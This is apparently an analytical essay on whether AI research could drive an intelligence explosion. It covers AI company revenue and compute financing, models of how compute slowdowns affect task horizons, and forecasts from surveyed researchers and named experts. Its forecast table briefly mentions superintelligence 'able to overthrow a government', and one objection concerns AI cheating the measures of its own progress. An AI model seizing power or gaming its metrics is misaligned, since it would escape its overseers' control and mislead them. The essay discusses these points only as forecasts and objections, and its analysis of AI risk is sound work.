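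The total is slightly inconsistent because Anthropic counts the full price when a customer buys through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The trend is still clear, and the companies spend much of the money on chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

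Investors also lend against revenue that the companies have yet to earn. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure project in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Separate companies, rather than Anthropic, borrow the money to buy the chips or build the data centers, and repay the lenders from the rent they receive.

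Suppliers make these loans safer for lenders. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of TPUs, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accept 5.75% interest on most of that debt but charge 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't support. Google gives similar support for the data centers. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of compute. But if AI revenue collapsed, the suppliers would lose sales and have to pay their customers' debts at the same time.

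Companies also learn from deployed models. They can see where agents fail at real work and train the next model accordingly, and every copy of that model can use what the company learned from millions of sessions. This could become more important because, Chan and colleagues report, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. Rivals can learn from a deployed model too. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

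### Where the commercial loop could break

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after rising 144% the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Growth of 47% every quarter would still increase revenue almost fivefold in a year. However, $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, barely more than the $65 billion annualized revenue that the company had reportedly reached by the end of July, so growth may have slowed a lot during the quarter.

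Costs rose faster than revenue. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, and it attributes the change mainly to compute rented at short notice. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for a donation program, it still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%. Lower prices and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million. If competition keeps pushing prices down, a company could serve many more customers without earning much more to spend on research.

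Customers may also decide that AI isn't worth the price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which the consulting firm Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. This was in June, and revenue grew a lot in the following months, so the complaints had not yet stopped the loop.

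A lasting slowdown would do more damage now because spending commitments are so large. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The plan makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

The big cloud companies are also spending close to their limits. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending at nearly $700 billion this year. Epoch AI projected in June that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would need to borrow more or use their savings. Investment in AI data centers and equipment reached 1.4% of American economic output early this year, twice its earlier share. Three more doublings would bring it above 11%, a level it could hardly reach unless AI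 was already making the economy much larger.

You and Bye suggest that this year's revenue growth may be temporary. Coding agents became good enough to sell widely in late 2025, as chatbots had three years before, and growth could slow once most interested customers have them. But each new ability could open another market, such as office work outside programming. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's entire world economy in about six years. They don't treat this as a forecast, but it means that within six years either growth must slow or AI must have transformed the economy.

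The commercial loop is too slow to produce a rapid takeoff by itself, because more than a year can pass between a rise in revenue and the delivery of the chips it pays for. The loop mainly increases the stock of chips on which a software intelligence explosion could begin.

### What slower compute growth would do

Under OpenAI's plans, as reported in 2025, its compute would grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how this slowdown would affect the length of task that AI can complete.

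In their model, a longer time horizon comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and better algorithms come from more experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, estimated at about 0.45. The term r is the standard measure of returns to research effort, with effort measured by experimental compute. Because γ and r are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

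They tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and about 95% after a correction for how well each model's training data suited its size. The fit is good, but it comes from only two families, and the largest models fell slightly below the line.

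With OpenAI's planned slowdown, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI had to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay would be seven years. The slowdown would delay distant milestones most because AI would reach the nearer ones before it began. If the largest models' slightly weaker results are a sign of diminishing returns, the delays would be longer. A one-week horizon, for example, would come seven years late instead of two.

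The model assumes that extra researchers, human or AI, contribute nothing without extra compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still reduced growth in the time horizon by about 45%. But they assumed that staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, and AI could increase the research workforce far more than that.

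Later events count against the model by Whitfill and colleagues. When they fitted it, time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, and compute was growing at nearly the same rate. Horizons now double every 3.6 months. By the model's rule, compute should be growing about tenfold a year, but spending on it has grown only three- to fourfold, and falling prices for computing power are unlikely to make up the difference. Something else must have contributed, such as better training methods or AI's own work on research.

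The faster pace also makes a future slowdown matter less. If AI's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a month of human work (about 170 hours) in under ten months. At half that pace, it would take about 19 months. The delay would still help anyone preparing for such systems, but it is much shorter than four years.

### What a wider takeoff would need

A company could pay for a software intelligence explosion with the money it already has. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover its operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for about two years without any revenue. Whether a company would have enough chips for experiments is much less certain. If its chip supply grew at the global rate, it might have 2.5 times as many chips after a year. By Greenblatt's formula, this would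 make progress about 50% faster. That increase is small compared with the effect of a strong software feedback loop, but it could matter if the loop were slightly too weak to sustain itself.

Running enough AI for the whole economy is a much bigger task than running enough for AI research. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would be a huge addition to AI research, but the world has about 500 times as many human workers. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, one company would need about four years to match that number. The same chips could also run that many digital workers if software became 500 times more efficient, which takes about 17 months in Chan and colleagues' worked example. A software intelligence explosion could therefore supply an enormous amount of office work without new data centers.

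It could not supply factories, laboratories or robots in the same way. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI far better than people might not greatly speed up technological progress as a whole, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulations. Restrictions on new data centers could delay the physical expansion by years, but they would do little to stop a software intelligence explosion that could run on existing chips.

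## What researchers and forecasters expect

People who have seen much the same evidence disagree widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is. Some doubt that AI will take over AI research soon. Others expect it to, but doubt that progress would then accelerate for long without more chips. A third group thinks that even rapid progress inside AI companies would change the rest of the world slowly.

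### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how researchers reason about a rapid takeoff. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

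Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a path in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. But 16 interviews also included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people named compute as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues later tested struggled in the same way.

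Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress fail. One academic said that people who raise the subject at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, so we can't tell from the split which side has judged the evidence better.

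The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and they found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher sorted the interviews into themes, and Claude classified participants' positions for the charts. The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. The paper defines an intelligence explosion in one place as "exponential growth in AI capabilities" and in another as explosive growth beyond our comprehension. By many measures AI progress is already exponential, so someone could expect an intelligence explosion under the first definition but not the second.

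The interviewers also asked what would change people's minds. One company researcher was watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, which was perhaps five doublings away and, at four months per doubling, would arrive in spring 2027. Models would reach it a few months earlier if they continued at the current pace from November's 27 hours. A PhD student wanted to see AI propose a new approach to post-training and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Epoch AI's InnovationEval includes a similar challenge, which no agent has yet fully met.

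### A forecast with a deadline

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general). Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

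Compressing six years of AI progress into two would require much faster growth in effective compute. Suppose that training compute grew fourfold a year from 2018 to 2024 and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grew 12-fold a year, or about 3 million-fold in six years. Matching that in two years would require growth of about 1,700-fold a year.

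Participants also said how test results would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts' median forecast would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, which would close most of the gap between the two groups. Success on day-long research tasks would make little difference, because many participants already expected it by 2027. Agents don't yet do open-ended projects this well, since reviewers rejected both papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues.

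AI progress has sped up since the survey. If the Epoch Capabilities Index tracks effective compute reasonably well, two years of growth at the index's pace from June to November 2026 would probably be enough for a "yes". But METR's figures for all developers show a smaller speed-up, and the two-year period has to begin by January 2027. Both medians now look somewhat low, although a "yes" would still require two years of progress at a pace that has lasted about five months so far.

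The participants also expected post-training to be the likeliest source of a speed-up, whereas OpenAI's recent data show one in pretraining.

There were so few participants that one person changing their mind could noticeably shift a median, and the participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The outcome would also be hard to judge, because the definition of effective compute relies on an imaginary panel of experts comparing the economic value of different models.

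The two groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration in AI progress. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme changes. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a separate panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, reports that the two groups usually make similar forecasts, but that experts tend to predict more progress when they differ.

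### How soon AI could do the research

In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (Clark, May 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that Clark gave a 30% chance by 2027 and relied mainly on trends in benchmark scores. His forecast would look weaker if agents kept setting benchmark records through 2027 but still needed people to choose the experiments and throw out bad results.

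The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems from a high school mathematics competition. By the autumn of 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

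Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. He argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, while mathematicians want to understand their subject. He thinks many of those methods come from persistence and from combining known ideas. He gives the example of the transformer, whose central technique, attention, had already been found. A friend of his who works in AI believes researchers could have invented the whole design two years earlier.

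Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that AI researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that the same kind of work improves training data, since most of the gains in training data have come from better filtering and model-generated text.

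Pretraining loss is a real measure of progress, but a company that relied on it would have missed most of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mathematics is an unusually favorable case for AI because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, whereas testing a training method takes chips and time. This may be why Cunningham and Rush found a probable acceleration in mathematics but no clear one in algorithms. Patel's argument would look much weaker if AI solved famous problems for another year without discovering a training method as useful as Muon, which a person invented.

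Two other forecasters think superintelligence could come even sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, which fits the group's published forecasts. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If people were still directing AI research at the end of 2027, that would count heavily against Kokotajlo's forecast but only slightly against Christiano's.

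### Whether automated research would keep accelerating

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI could make years of progress in months with a fixed stock of chips and little new data. He puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doesn't rule out a software intelligence explosion but thinks the evidence is too weak to call one likely, which is consistent with the uncertainty in his own 2024 estimates of r.

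For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects far more than that and would presumably agree, so neither achievement would settle their dispute. A better test would be whether a company's models improve faster with each generation while its chip supply grows more slowly. If that continued for several generations, Erdil would probably be wrong.

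In a paper released on September 28 (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*), Chan and colleagues more cautiously conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but they don't give a probability. The 22 authors include Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI. Chan and colleagues say productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably getting close. Because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, they want governments to prepare in advance, starting with better information about how far companies have automated their research.

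A claim that something is possible is harder to refute than a forecast, but the paper concedes that a software-driven explosion looks impossible, on the limited data available, if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Company records showing that small experiments rarely predict full-size results would therefore be strong evidence against the claim. The case for preparing would weaken less, because an unexpected explosion could be very harmful and better chips might still cause one.

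In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks AI will be better than any human at some kinds of engineering within a few years, such as making thousands of chips work together. This would make experiments much easier to run, but he doesn't expect it to make the models themselves dramatically different. Naam's argument that improvements are getting harder to find supports his view. Lambert would be wrong if faster engineering soon led to models that learned new kinds of work as easily as people do.

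### Why adoption might set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, think AI will change society at the pace people and institutions can adopt it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously but are still "normal" technologies in their sense. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said this view holds unless the trend breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement, so an intelligence explosion would be an exception he already allows for.

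Narayanan was more specific in his latest statement, a September response to Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research work. He predicted that in most office jobs, even fully automating individual tasks would not cause a sudden change, because people would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He pointed to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams release software moderately faster, but it's unclear whether users are much better off. Like Trammell, he worries that similar models will produce similar ideas.

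Software engineering is a useful precedent because it uses the same tools and the same kind of worker as AI research. But AI companies have an unusually strong reason to automate the work between tasks, since the first to do so could pull ahead of its competitors. METR also later attributed the acceleration at Anthropic mostly to AI, which is some evidence that automating tasks can speed up the whole process. Narayanan's prediction would be wrong if progress sped up sharply as AI came to lead nearly all research tasks. The broader claim about adoption would be wrong if hospitals, factories and governments changed within months of a laboratory advance.

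Narayanan sees the human bottleneck as desirable because it keeps people in control, and suggests that governments regulate AI research that runs without people. If they did, full automation might come late for political reasons, and we would learn little about whether it could have caused an intelligence explosion.

### Interests and definitions

Chan and colleagues' paper has four authors who work for or are affiliated with Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft, all of which benefit if investors expect AI to improve quickly. Salvaggio points out that METR's redacted report on Anthropic came out two weeks before the company's shares began trading.

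Employment doesn't fully explain the forecasts, though. Erdil works for a leading AI company and is among the more doubtful, while Kokotajlo works for a forecasting group and expects an intelligence explosion soon. Skeptics have a stake in their views too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they were expanding their essay into a book. Company researchers also know things that outsiders don't, so ignoring their views would remove information as well as bias.

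The forecasts are hard to compare because they describe different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that could build its own successor without people | 30% by 2027, over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
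| Kokotajlo | An explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | An explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| METR pilot, experts | Effective compute growing three times as fast | 20% before 2029 |
| METR pilot, superforecasters | Effective compute growing three times as fast | 8% before 2029 |

Clark and Erdil could both be right. If AI learned to build its own successor in 2028 but r was below 1, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down. Clark's forecast might also be hard to check, because it is about what an AI system could plausibly do, and a company might have such a system without ever letting it work alone.
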